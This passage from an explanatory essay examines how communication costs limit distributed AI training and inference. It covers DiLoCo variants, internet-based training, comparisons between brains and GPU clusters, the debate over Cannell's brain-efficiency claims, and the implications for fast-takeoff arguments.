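average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum of (θ at the last exchange − θ now)

The second optimizer has momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. This gives much better models than simply averaging the learners' parameters.

If learners exchange results every 24 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls 24-fold. But the whole model still has to cross the network at once, so the links need as much peak capacity as before. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. It also lets learners keep training while a fragment is being sent.

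Learners in both versions still have to wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Learners send fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program can update a fragment after only one learner reports, but it uses any spare time to wait for more. Learners that have processed more tokens get more weight in the average. If a learner fails, the others continue, and it later copies an up-to-date model from a healthy learner.

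These methods keep long-distance delays out of most steps, but none of them removes the latency wall, because each learner must still perform its own steps in order.

### Simulated savings and real runs

The largest savings that Google reports come from simulations. To keep chips computing 95% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres with one-second steps, ordinary data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84. Decoupled DiLoCo would have needed 3.3 gigabits per second without compressing the exchanged changes from 16 bits to 4. With five-second steps, the requirements fell to 40 gigabits per second for data parallelism and 0.17 for Decoupled DiLoCo with compression.

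*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. With eight learners, the cluster did 88% of the useful work it could have done without failures, compared with 27% for ordinary data parallelism. The paper's headline chart shows this comparison, which overstates the advantage over existing methods because Google's Gemini team had already described a way to drop the affected chips and continue with the rest. Doing so raised the conventional figure to 58%.

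The simulated chips were also unusually fragile. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, each GPU accounted for roughly one interruption every nine or ten years, assuming eight GPUs per server. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 126,000 of the simulated ones. In the nearest simulated case, with 150,000 chips, eight learners achieved 98%, compared with 88% for the improved conventional method and 72% for the ordinary one, a much smaller advantage than the headline result suggests.

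Google trained Gemma 4 models with Decoupled DiLoCo to measure their quality. They averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as when all the learners were in one data centre.

Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. But he and his colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large conventional run would install more bandwidth first. NVIDIA's two-site run, which lost less than 4% of its speed, is a better guide to how conventional training performs when a company prepares for it.

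Sending less data would save little on a ten-gigawatt project, since the entire network in Epoch AI's analysis accounts for less than 0.2% of the cost. Tolerating failures and using scattered spare chips are more valuable. Google tested the use of spare chips with a 2-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of learners for part of the run to imitate chips that are free at night. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time, while conventional training gained nothing because connecting the extra chips took too long.

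### What rare exchanges cost in quality

Between exchanges, the learners' models drift apart, and an average of several different models may be worse than one model trained on all the data. The loss appears to be small at the sizes tested so far. With eight learners and no failures, average benchmark scores were:

| Model and training data | Text: conventional | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Images: conventional | Images: Decoupled DiLoCo |
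|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion parameters, 72 billion tokens | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion parameters, 141 billion tokens | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

With longer training, the 2-billion-parameter model caught up with and then overtook its conventionally trained counterpart. Larger models matched conventionally trained ones on text but scored one or two points lower on images, a difference that may be noise. After identical further training, the 5-billion-parameter model from Decoupled DiLoCo scored 3 points lower than the conventionally trained one on a knowledge test and 12 points higher on a mathematics test.

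Learners' changes are harder to combine when there are more learners. In the smallest model, going from 8 to 16 learners left the text score unchanged but cut the image score from 37.6 to 33.6. One cause is that the learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions. If M such changes have the same length, their average is shorter by a factor of √M, so with 16 learners the shared model moves only a quarter as far as each learner did. To correct for this, Google's method averages the lengths and directions separately. Without the correction, the image score with 16 learners was 28.2.

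Waiting too little also harms the model. In a test with two generations of chips, the slowest learners trailed the fastest by at least 18%. Waiting for all eight learners left the chips doing useful work only 84% of the time. Updating as soon as one learner sent its update eliminated the idle time but reduced the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. A short wait for others restored the score to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy. Rare, loose synchronization therefore works, but it needs careful tuning.

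Douillard and colleagues expect the method to improve relative to conventional training as models grow. Their results on text fit that, but they tested it only at scales far below those that would require 23 sites. Training their 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The ten-gigawatt run would take more than a million times as much and use more sites than the largest number of learners they tested.

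### Training over the open internet

Training on volunteers' chips is harder because the links are slower and the volunteers can leave at any time. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed test so far in *Agora*. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, their company, Pluralis Research, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In all, 330 outside machines took part, most with consumer GPUs, though Pluralis admitted only about 60 at a time.

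Most of these GPUs could not hold the whole model during training, so Pluralis split it into a pipeline of seven stages. Such a pipeline would normally send 671 megabits from each stage to the next for every sequence of 4,096 tokens, which takes more than three seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Pluralis designed the model so that each token's activations could be described by about 51 numbers instead of 5,120, which cut the transfer to about 0.03 seconds. Machines running the same stage trained separately and averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps while they kept computing.

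The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s training a similar model. That is impressive for home and office connections, but the run was only partly open. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and supplied about a quarter of the machines in each intermediate stage. Its machines also did all the averaging.

The model's loss ended slightly above that of a centrally trained reference over the steps both covered. The reference used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not the effect of sending less data.

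Larger models should be easier to train over the internet in one respect. Doubling the number of values that represent each token doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the arithmetic within each stage. Each unit of arithmetic then needs half as much bandwidth, and the machines have more computing to do while data is in transit.

The difficulty is finding enough machines and keeping them in sync. The training took 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/16,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 even for the largest internet-trained models it considered. The machines in the Pluralis run had a combined peak speed equal to about 40 H100s, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.11 million.

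At the same efficiency, matching Grok 4's compute in 40 days would take about 1.6 million such machines, compared with roughly 100 working at once in the Pluralis run. Many more copies of each stage would then have to stay in agreement. The last stage of the Pluralis run slowed the whole pipeline, but the company kept it at 16 copies because it expected that with more, the copies would drift apart and training would converge more slowly.

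## How far the comparison between brains and clusters holds

Moving information becomes harder as brains and clusters grow, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly has used brains to consider how computers might scale. In The Technium's *Brains of White Matter*, he asked, "Will bigger computers just be whale brains?" A sperm whale's brain weighs about 8 kilograms, six times as much as a human's, and a large whale's cortex has about 1.6 times the surface area of a human's. Kelly doubts that whales are correspondingly smarter, partly because white matter has to grow faster than the tissue it connects. He sees the same pattern in desktop computers, where the wires, transformers and circuit boards weigh thousands of times as much as the chips.

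But weight matters little in a data centre. Stacy Rasgon estimates that networking accounts for 13% of spending on an AI data centre, a third as much as GPUs. Kelly also wondered whether a hundred times more processing power would do more than speed up the same computation. In language models it has, because larger training runs have produced models with abilities that smaller ones lacked.

Werbos and Wack argue more specifically that communication costs grow faster than computing costs in both brains and AI, and that at a large enough scale these costs prevent further expansion. For brains, they point to white matter, and for AI, to self-attention, the operation in which a language model compares every token in a text with every other. They acknowledge that white matter takes up volume while attention takes up memory and processing, but they treat the resulting limit as the same.

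### White matter and self-attention

Self-attention is quadratic in the length of a text, not in the number of chips in a cluster. A text of n tokens takes about n² comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples the work. But a company that doubles its cluster can keep its texts the same length and process more of them at once. Tokens in different texts don't attend to one another, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of texts.

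In the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, attention takes about 100,000 FLOP per layer for each pair of tokens, because the layer calculates a score from two lists of 25,000 numbers and then adds another weighted list of the same length. The layer's 5 billion parameters take 10 billion FLOP per token, however long the text is. In a text of 8,000 tokens, attention therefore adds at most 8% to the arithmetic, and it needs as much arithmetic as the parameters only at about 100,000 tokens. Doubling the model's width doubles the arithmetic for attention but quadruples the rest, so for texts of a given length, attention takes a smaller share in larger models.

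Engineers may have to split a very long text among several chips. Each chip then receives two lists of numbers for every token that the other chips hold. If the number of chips stays the same, doubling the length of the text doubles this traffic but quadruples the arithmetic. Each chip therefore does more computing for each number it receives, and communication is less likely to limit its speed. Larger brains, by contrast, devote a greater share of their volume to white matter, the wiring that connects distant regions.

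Werbos and Wack also match strategies in animals to designs in AI. They compare rodents, which avoid high wiring costs by staying small, to distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. In primates, the fraction of neurons with long axons falls as brain size increases, and they compare this to models that send each token to only some of their experts. The human strategy is more speculative. Human neurons have fewer ion channels than a rule that fits nine other mammals would predict, and the saved energy may support long-distance wiring. They compare this to a computer that mixes efficient processor cores with powerful ones.

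The rodent comparison works well, since a model that fits on a few chips needs few long links. The primate comparison is weaker because mixture-of-experts models reduce arithmetic more than communication. A neuron without a long axon needs no long-distance wiring, but each token must still be sent to the chips that hold its experts. In the GB300 example, that traffic could exceed the traffic from tensor parallelism.

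Werbos and Wack compare bird brains to models that replace self-attention. Such models would need less arithmetic to process long texts, but chips training them in parallel would still have to combine their gradients.

### What is scarce, and how signals travel

Space and energy are scarce in a brain. AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* estimates that a human brain already contains about 850,000 kilometres of axons and dendrites.

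The resources that are scarce for a cluster differ from those that are scarce for a brain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible constraints on training: power, chip manufacturing, data and the latency wall, of which only the last is a communication limit. Power is often scarce at a particular place and time rather than overall. According to Epoch AI, US grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request for a connection above 200 megawatts.

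The links also differ. An axon connects one neuron to a fixed set of targets and carries little data. In *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell assumes an average of 10 bits per second per axon. At that rate, the 200–250 million fibres of the human corpus callosum would together carry 2 to 2.5 gigabits per second. One GPU's 800-gigabit-per-second connection carries at least 320 times as much. Some neurons transmit up to 90 bits per second, but even if every callosal fibre did, the GPU's connection would carry about 35 times as much.

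A GPU can use the same connection to reach any other GPU in the cluster, because a switched network lets every pair of chips share the same links. A brain needs separate fibres for its long-distance connections.

Signals also travel far faster in a cluster than in a brain. By Cannell's figures, light in fibre travels about two million times faster than signals in the fastest axons, which move at 100 metres per second.

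Finally, engineers can redesign a cluster much faster than evolution can redesign a brain. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. NVIDIA increased the number of GPUs that share fast links from 8 to 72 by moving from servers to racks. Evolution changes brains over many generations, and the animals have to survive and reproduce at every stage.

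### How fast the burden grows

How quickly a cluster's communication burden grows with its size depends on what counts as wiring. The table compares several measures for clusters with those for brains. Size means grey-matter volume in the first row, the number of cortical neurons in the next two rows, and the number of chips in the rest.

| Quantity | Exponent | Rise over a 256-fold increase in size |
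|---|---|---|
| White matter per unit of grey matter, 59 mammals | 0.23 | 3.6-fold |
| White matter per cortical neuron, primates | 0.08 | 1.6-fold |
| White matter per cortical neuron, rodents | 1.01 | 270-fold |
| Switches per chip, from two tiers to three | 0.09 | 1.7-fold |
| Length of the longest cables, chips on one floor | 0.50 | 16-fold |
| Traffic per unit of arithmetic, same model and batch | 0.25 | 4-fold |

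Clusters do much better than brains when the number of switches per chip is compared with the ratio of white to grey matter. Their advantage also widens with size, because switches per chip grow with the number of tiers, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of chips, rather than as a power law. The equivalent power-law exponent falls from 0.20 between one and two tiers to 0.09 between two and three, and 0.06 between three and four.

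But if a chip corresponds to a neuron, it is fairer to compare switches per chip with white matter per neuron. In primates, white matter per neuron grows about as slowly as switches per chip, while in rodents it grows far faster. Whether wiring grows faster in brains or in clusters therefore depends on the unit of comparison and the animal.

Cable length in a cluster grows faster than white matter does relative to grey matter in a brain. Longer fibres add to white matter's volume, so their length matters a great deal in a brain, but length matters much less in a cluster because optical fibre is cheap. Even eight pairs of kilometre-long fibres per GPU would cost only about $450 at Epoch AI's prices, compared with about $81,000 per chip for the whole of Colossus 2.

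The exponent for traffic is close to the one for brains only by coincidence. The traffic exponent applies when engineers divide one training step among more and more chips, using the best arrangement that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found. Companies with larger clusters usually also train larger models with larger batches, which gives each chip more work between exchanges. The brain's exponent comes from longer fibres and a thicker cortex, neither of which appears in the traffic calculation.

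These exponents leave out how large the burden is to begin with. White matter fills 44% of the human cortex, while the upper two tiers of the network use only about 4% of the power at Meta's GB200 site. Counting switches also leaves out optics, failures and the time chips spend waiting for the slowest one. These could grow faster than the number of switches, and comparing volumes would miss them.

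### Crossing time and computing time

How much a delay matters depends on how long the system can wait. A typical electrical pulse in a neuron lasts about a millisecond, and the fastest axons take 1 to 5 milliseconds to carry a signal across a large brain. In Epoch AI's hypothetical ten-gigawatt cluster, a message takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres, but the cluster updates its model only once every 4.8 seconds. By this measure, distance is far less of a problem for a cluster that spans a continent than for a brain.

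The result depends heavily on which operation has to wait:

| System | Crossing time | Operation | Time for the operation | Crossing time ÷ operation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, median long-distance axon | 10.2 ms | One pulse | 1 ms | 10 |
| Human brain, median long-distance axon | 10.2 ms | Proposed forward and backward cycle | 153 ms | 0.07 |
| Cluster across 4,800 km | 24 ms | One update of the model | 4.8 s | 0.005 |
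| Cluster across 4,800 km | 24 ms | One layer, forward pass | 3.9 ms | 6 |
| Cluster across 1 km | 0.005 ms | One layer, forward pass | 3.9 ms | 0.001 |
| Cluster across 1 km | 0.005 ms | Smallest matrix multiplication | 0.0045 ms | 1.1 |

The 153-millisecond cycle comes from a theory Werbos and Wack favour, in which the cortex alternates between a forward pass and a backward pass that corrects errors. In one set of recordings, the second half of each cycle looked more like a mirror image of the first than a repeat of it. If the theory is right, a cycle is the closest counterpart to a training step, and long axons delay it much less than the comparison with a single pulse suggests. The theory still needs tests in other species and other parts of the cortex.

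In the GB300 example, each group of eight chips takes 3.9 milliseconds to process a microbatch of about 7,800 tokens in one layer's forward pass. If those eight chips were spread across the continent, each exchange would take at least six times as long as that computation. The 160 exchanges each chip makes per step would add at least 3.8 seconds to a step that now takes 1.28 seconds, even with unlimited bandwidth.

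How far apart chips can be depends heavily on how often they exchange data. To keep travel time below 5% of computing time, chips that exchange data at every layer would have to be within about 39 kilometres of each other, even if each exchange needed only one trip between them. If they exchanged data every 4.8 seconds, the limit would be 48,000 kilometres, more than the Earth's circumference. Bandwidth would usually limit chips that share a layer to distances much shorter than 39 kilometres, because tensor parallelism sends so much data.

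Slack also shrinks as engineers divide the work more finely. At Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency wall, each matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds and the messages take another 4.5. Light travels about 900 metres through fibre in 4.5 microseconds, so a signal would take about as long to cross even a single-site cluster as the cluster takes to do one multiplication. The same is true of a brain if the unit of computing is a single pulse.

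### Is the brain already near a physical limit?

Cannell compares brains and chips for another reason, to argue that a fast takeoff is less likely. If a brain already uses about as little energy as physics allows, hardware that matches it will have little room left to improve. AI then could not gain many more orders of magnitude from better chips soon after reaching human level.

Much of the argument concerns the energy needed to send one bit along a wire. It starts from Landauer's principle, according to which erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. (One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.) A bit stored with so little energy would be wrong almost half the time, so Cannell allows 1 electronvolt for a reliable one. He then treats a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that passing the bit from one tile to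 the next uses up this energy. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so:

energy per bit per millimetre ≈ 1,000,000 × 1.6 × 10^-19 joules = 160 femtojoules

Cannell rounds the result to about 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), or 10 for weaker signals with elaborate error correction. Wires on real chips use similar amounts of energy, which he regards as support for the model.

The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.85 watts for the brain, using 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 10 bits per second and AI Impacts' figure of 850,000 kilometres of fibre. Levy and Calvert's estimate of 3.5 watts for communication in the cortex is about four times as high, though the two figures cover different parts of the brain. Cannell concludes that the brain's wiring is within about a factor of ten of the limit, and that GPUs sold in 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of theirs.

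### The prize and the replies

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered $250 on the LessWrong forum for a check of these claims, and Cannell matched the offer. The contest drew more than 100 technical comments. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, four people won $150 each: Ege Erdil, the physicist Steven Byrnes, and two pseudonymous users, DaemonicSigil and spxtr. Erdil also worked on the limits to training runs. Gietelink Oldenziel judged the entries as a layman. He had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but the contest left him "much more skeptical" of it.

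In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil objects that erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy but moving one does not. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A wire therefore need not lose energy at every nanometre, unless its design erases and copies the signal along the way.

Byrnes explains the losses on real chips differently in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. Changing the voltage on a wire means charging or discharging it, which takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so chips use the same voltage on their wires. But about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to distinguish a signal from noise, and using that voltage on the wires would reduce losses by a factor of about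 500,000.

Byrnes's explanation also accounts for the agreement between Cannell's figure and real chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, give a typical wire capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre. Capacitance measures how much charge the wire takes up at a given voltage, and the energy is:

energy = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

For one millimetre of wire, this gives 25 femtojoules at 0.5 volts and 100 at 1 volt. Standard circuit theory therefore gives Cannell's range without any tiles, and the result depends on voltage, which engineers could in principle lower.

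The user spxtr gave a counterexample which shows that Cannell's range is not a universal limit on wires. If a 100-metre coaxial cable starts with 1 watt of signal power at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts reach the other end and the rest becomes heat. In theory, the cable could carry about 160 gigabits per second while losing about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is 200 times below the bottom of Cannell's range. Such a cable is far too thick to use on a chip, however.

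Cannell replied that his claim covers only conventional computers, which erase information as they work, and agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation". This claim is much weaker, because it leaves open how much a better kind of wire or switch could achieve.

Cannell had a stronger point about computation in synapses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has argued that a fast takeoff is likely, estimated that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell answers that a brain performs perhaps 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, or about 600,000 electronvolts per operation. A millionfold improvement would leave less than 1 electronvolt for an operation that he compares to reading, multiplying and updating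 a stored value. However, a machine may not need to imitate synapses to match human thinking, so this is a limit on copying the brain's method rather than on intelligence.

The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*. Riedel gave the example of biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Together, these objections make it hard to maintain that physics leaves no room to improve on the brain.

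### How much better chips could get

Cannell and the critics disagree less about the chips companies could soon build. Byrnes lists several ways to combine low-voltage wires with reliable switches, including tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches, and some have worked in laboratories. But he doubts that manufacturers will adopt any of them soon, because every chip would need billions of these devices to work, at an acceptable cost.

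Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023. The estimate is very uncertain, and their range for transistor switching alone spans more than three orders of magnitude. Better insulators could reduce wire capacitance, but probably by no more than a factor of four. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) gives specifications for a GB200 rack that work out to about 5.5 × 10^12 such operations per joule, about 1/850 of the estimated limit. The gap is larger for a rack partly because its power also supplies switches and ordinary processors.

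A 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would still matter a great deal, but GPUs have doubled in efficiency only about every 2.7 years, and at that rate the gain would take about two decades. AI might speed up the design work, but factories would still have to make the new chips.

Energy efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure. A comment on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* points out that an AI server could use 1,000 times as much power as a human brain and its electricity would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the server would use 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell largely agreed and said that the supply of GPUs was a much tighter constraint. He added that the world's power production, which he put at less than 5 terawatts, would support only 250 million such servers.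 That limits the number of servers but not the ability of each one. Efficiency matters more for robots, which have to carry their power supply.

Cooling raises the same problem. Cannell calculated that shrinking a brain to a tenth of its width at the same power would raise its temperature to about 1,180 kelvin. Critics replied that he had used a formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation, as in empty space. Blood cools brains, and engineers can cool chips with air or liquid. Cannell said the calculation was not central to his argument. But a design that is close to optimal under one set of constraints can be easy to improve once an engineer can change them.

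### Which brain findings carry over

The comparison holds best for locality. Both brains and clusters keep most communication local because communicating over longer distances takes more resources. AI Impacts estimates that short connections averaging 0.68 millimetres make up about 80% of the brain's total fibre length, and long myelinated fibres make up the rest. In the GB300 example, 84% of the data stays within racks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first measures fibre length and the second measures data.

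Keeping data close to where it is used also saves energy inside a chip. Ho and colleagues put the energy of a 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules and that of fetching one 16-bit number from memory at about 80,000. Brains avoid most of this energy use by storing a connection's strength in the synapse that uses it. Cannell calculates that a GPU reading the connection strengths of a brain-sized network from memory 100 times per second would use 300 kilowatts for the reading alone. GPUs reduce the energy per token by using each number they fetch for many tokens at once, which a brain cannot do.

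Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, tested whether another local feature of brains would help artificial networks. A real neuron can process signals separately in each branch of its dendrites before combining them. The researchers gave the units of an image-recognition network similar branches and used fewer units to keep the total number of parameters the same. With 16 branches per unit, the network needed only a quarter as many units to be about as accurate as the original, so its layers passed on a quarter as many numbers.

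The result also held when the researchers removed 85% of the parameters, and they report similar results for other networks, including transformers. But they estimated the communication savings from the number of units and the length of simulated paths, rather than from energy use or training time on a large cluster. The experiment is good evidence that local processing can replace some communication, but not that doing so would make frontier training much cheaper.

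Clusters, like brains, can be divided into modules. *Multicluster training* describes how Google grouped its TPU chips into superpods of 4,096 to train Gemini. Each superpod held one copy of the model and exchanged data with the others for data parallelism. Like the compartments in Braitenberg's imaginary cortex, a superpod does most of its work internally and sends less data over longer links.

Brains and clusters both benefit from sparse long-distance communication. In a brain, it is sparse because there are relatively few long axons, whereas a cluster may have enough links for any chip to reach any other, and engineers reduce the traffic by choosing what to send and how often. With a training method such as DiLoCo, they can change the schedule of exchanges in software, but a brain would have to grow different connections to make a similar change.

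The 1.23 exponent does not apply to clusters, because it varies even among mammals and reflects features of the cortex, such as its thickness and the space that axons occupy, that have no counterpart in a data centre. AI Impacts notes that, depending on the hardware, long-distance communication could be the main limit on a brain-like computer or a trivial one.

Limits on brain size apply even less to clusters. Hofman's estimate depends on the anatomy of primate brains, and measurements of white matter are no basis for predicting where training reaches the latency wall.

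## What communication limits imply for a fast takeoff

Communication limits on clusters matter to a fast takeoff only if they affect whatever makes AI improve quickly. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until machines far surpassed people. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that whether this happens depends on the returns to reinvestment, meaning how much more capable an AI becomes by working on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. If each round of work brings a larger gain than the last, progress accelerates, and if returns fall quickly, it peters out. Yudkowsky wanted both sides of the debate to write down the return curves they assumed, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. Communication costs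 lower the returns on adding chips, but we can infer much less from them about the returns on better algorithms.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds working together. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, much as people think better than chimpanzees. Faster hardware leads to the speed form, and running more copies leads to the collective form. Larger training runs and better algorithms mainly improve quality.

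### The case for a gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output will double over some four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that the worse one will already transform the economy.

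In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that an earlier system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. For example, chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design, but none has got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano's essay had already answered that engineers select for usefulness and evolution did not, so usefulness should rise more smoothly in AI. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a modest change in design can bring much wider abilities. The human brain is also about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so rising wiring costs did not prevent that gain in ability.

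Tom Davidson quantified the gradual view in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency to estimate an AI's ability, and both grow faster as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. That is too slow to count as a fast takeoff, although small changes to the assumptions can shorten it to less than a year.

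### Larger training runs

No company can enlarge its training runs fast enough to reach the latency wall within a year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while the wall is about 40,000 times above Grok 4's compute. The figures for Colossus 2 show what a three-month run of each size would need if the chips kept 40% utilization:

| Training run | FLOP | Sites like Colossus 2 | Power for computing | Capital cost |
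|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 0.14 | 0.14 GW | $5 billion |
| Utilization starts to fall, baseline | 2 × 10^28 | 5.7 | 5.4 GW | $200 billion |
| Utilization starts to fall, faster batch growth | 3 × 10^30 | 860 | 810 GW | $31 trillion |
| Latency wall, 4-million-token batch | 2 × 10^31 | 5,700 | 5,400 GW | $200 trillion |

A run large enough to reach the communication wall would use more power than the world produces, which Cannell puts at less than 5,000 gigawatts. Even a run at the smallest of the communication limits would need nearly six sites as large as the largest one that exists. A new site can take up to two years to build, and connecting it to the grid can take longer. Within a year, chips, power and construction would therefore stop growth well before communication did.

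Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently advanced AI to get around such obstacles, for example by designing microscopic factories. If it could, communication might become the next constraint on training, but only after an enormous increase in computing power.

Communication matters more for training quickly than for training a huge model. A takeoff within a year probably needs several generations of models, so each training run has to be short. Halving the length of a run halves the arithmetic a site can do, but it cuts the largest run that communication limits allow to a quarter.

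Colossus 2 could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of this year's Claude models used, in 2.6 days at 40% utilization. On H100s, with the baseline assumptions, utilization would start to fall if the run had to finish in less than about 6 days. With 4-million-token batches, latency alone would make the run last at least 4.6 hours, however many chips the company had. Newer racks and larger batches would lower both limits. Communication would therefore hardly affect a takeoff in which companies train a new model every month, but it would hinder one that required training a new model from scratch every day.

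### Faster thinking

Latency limits a finished model more directly than it limits training. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so adding chips cannot split up the sequence. If every token has to pass through 100 layers, each layer has two multiplications in sequence, and each multiplication takes 9 microseconds including communication, then:

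minimum time per token = 100 × 2 × 9 microseconds = 1.8 milliseconds

With two sequential matrix multiplications per layer, the minimum time per token is 1.8 milliseconds, which allows about 550 tokens per second. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) counts four in a standard layer, two in self-attention and two in the block that follows it. That doubles the minimum time to 3.6 milliseconds and lowers the speed to about 280 tokens per second. Some models run the two blocks in parallel, which brings the count back to two.

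Erdil also explains why a company cannot simply use more GPUs. Generating a token means reading the model's parameters from memory, and more GPUs share that work. But they also have to combine their results several times per layer, and each exchange takes longer in a larger group. In Erdil's simplest model, with N GPUs:

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + model size ÷ (N × memory bandwidth)

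The square root again comes from cutting each matrix in both directions, which leaves only about √N GPUs in any one exchange. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of parameters, H100s give these results:

| GPUs | Communication | Reading memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 ms | 0.04 ms | 51 |

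Beyond 26 GPUs, adding more makes the model slower. The last row is too pessimistic because engineers would arrange that many GPUs as a tree instead of a ring, which would reduce the slowdown but not eliminate it.

For models that use all their parameters for every token, Erdil finds that the maximum speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would run at about a third of the speed. If a larger training run produces a larger model, that model's maximum thinking speed is therefore lower, unless the model is sparse.

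*Speculative decoding* partly avoids the limit by having a small, fast model guess the next several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. If the small model makes five guesses, each with an 80% chance of being right, Erdil's formula gives about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. The small model also takes time, so the real gain is closer to a factor of two. Even with this technique, Erdil's full model gives a ceiling of 189 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B on H100s and 215 for DeepSeek v3.

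The fastest systems of 2026 are well above those ceilings. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) reports that the chip company Cerebras runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) reports 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second for Llama 3.3 70B on Cerebras hardware, 11 to 13 times Erdil's ceiling for a model of that size. At those speeds, with four multiplications per layer, each multiplication takes at most 1.5 microseconds, unless speculative decoding accounts for some of the speed.

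Cerebras achieves this mainly by shortening the distances. It makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and stores the parameters in 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer rather than in separate memory chips. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator built for running models, went into full production in August, as reported in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026). Hart puts Groq's LPX service at up to 3,431 tokens per second on a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B.

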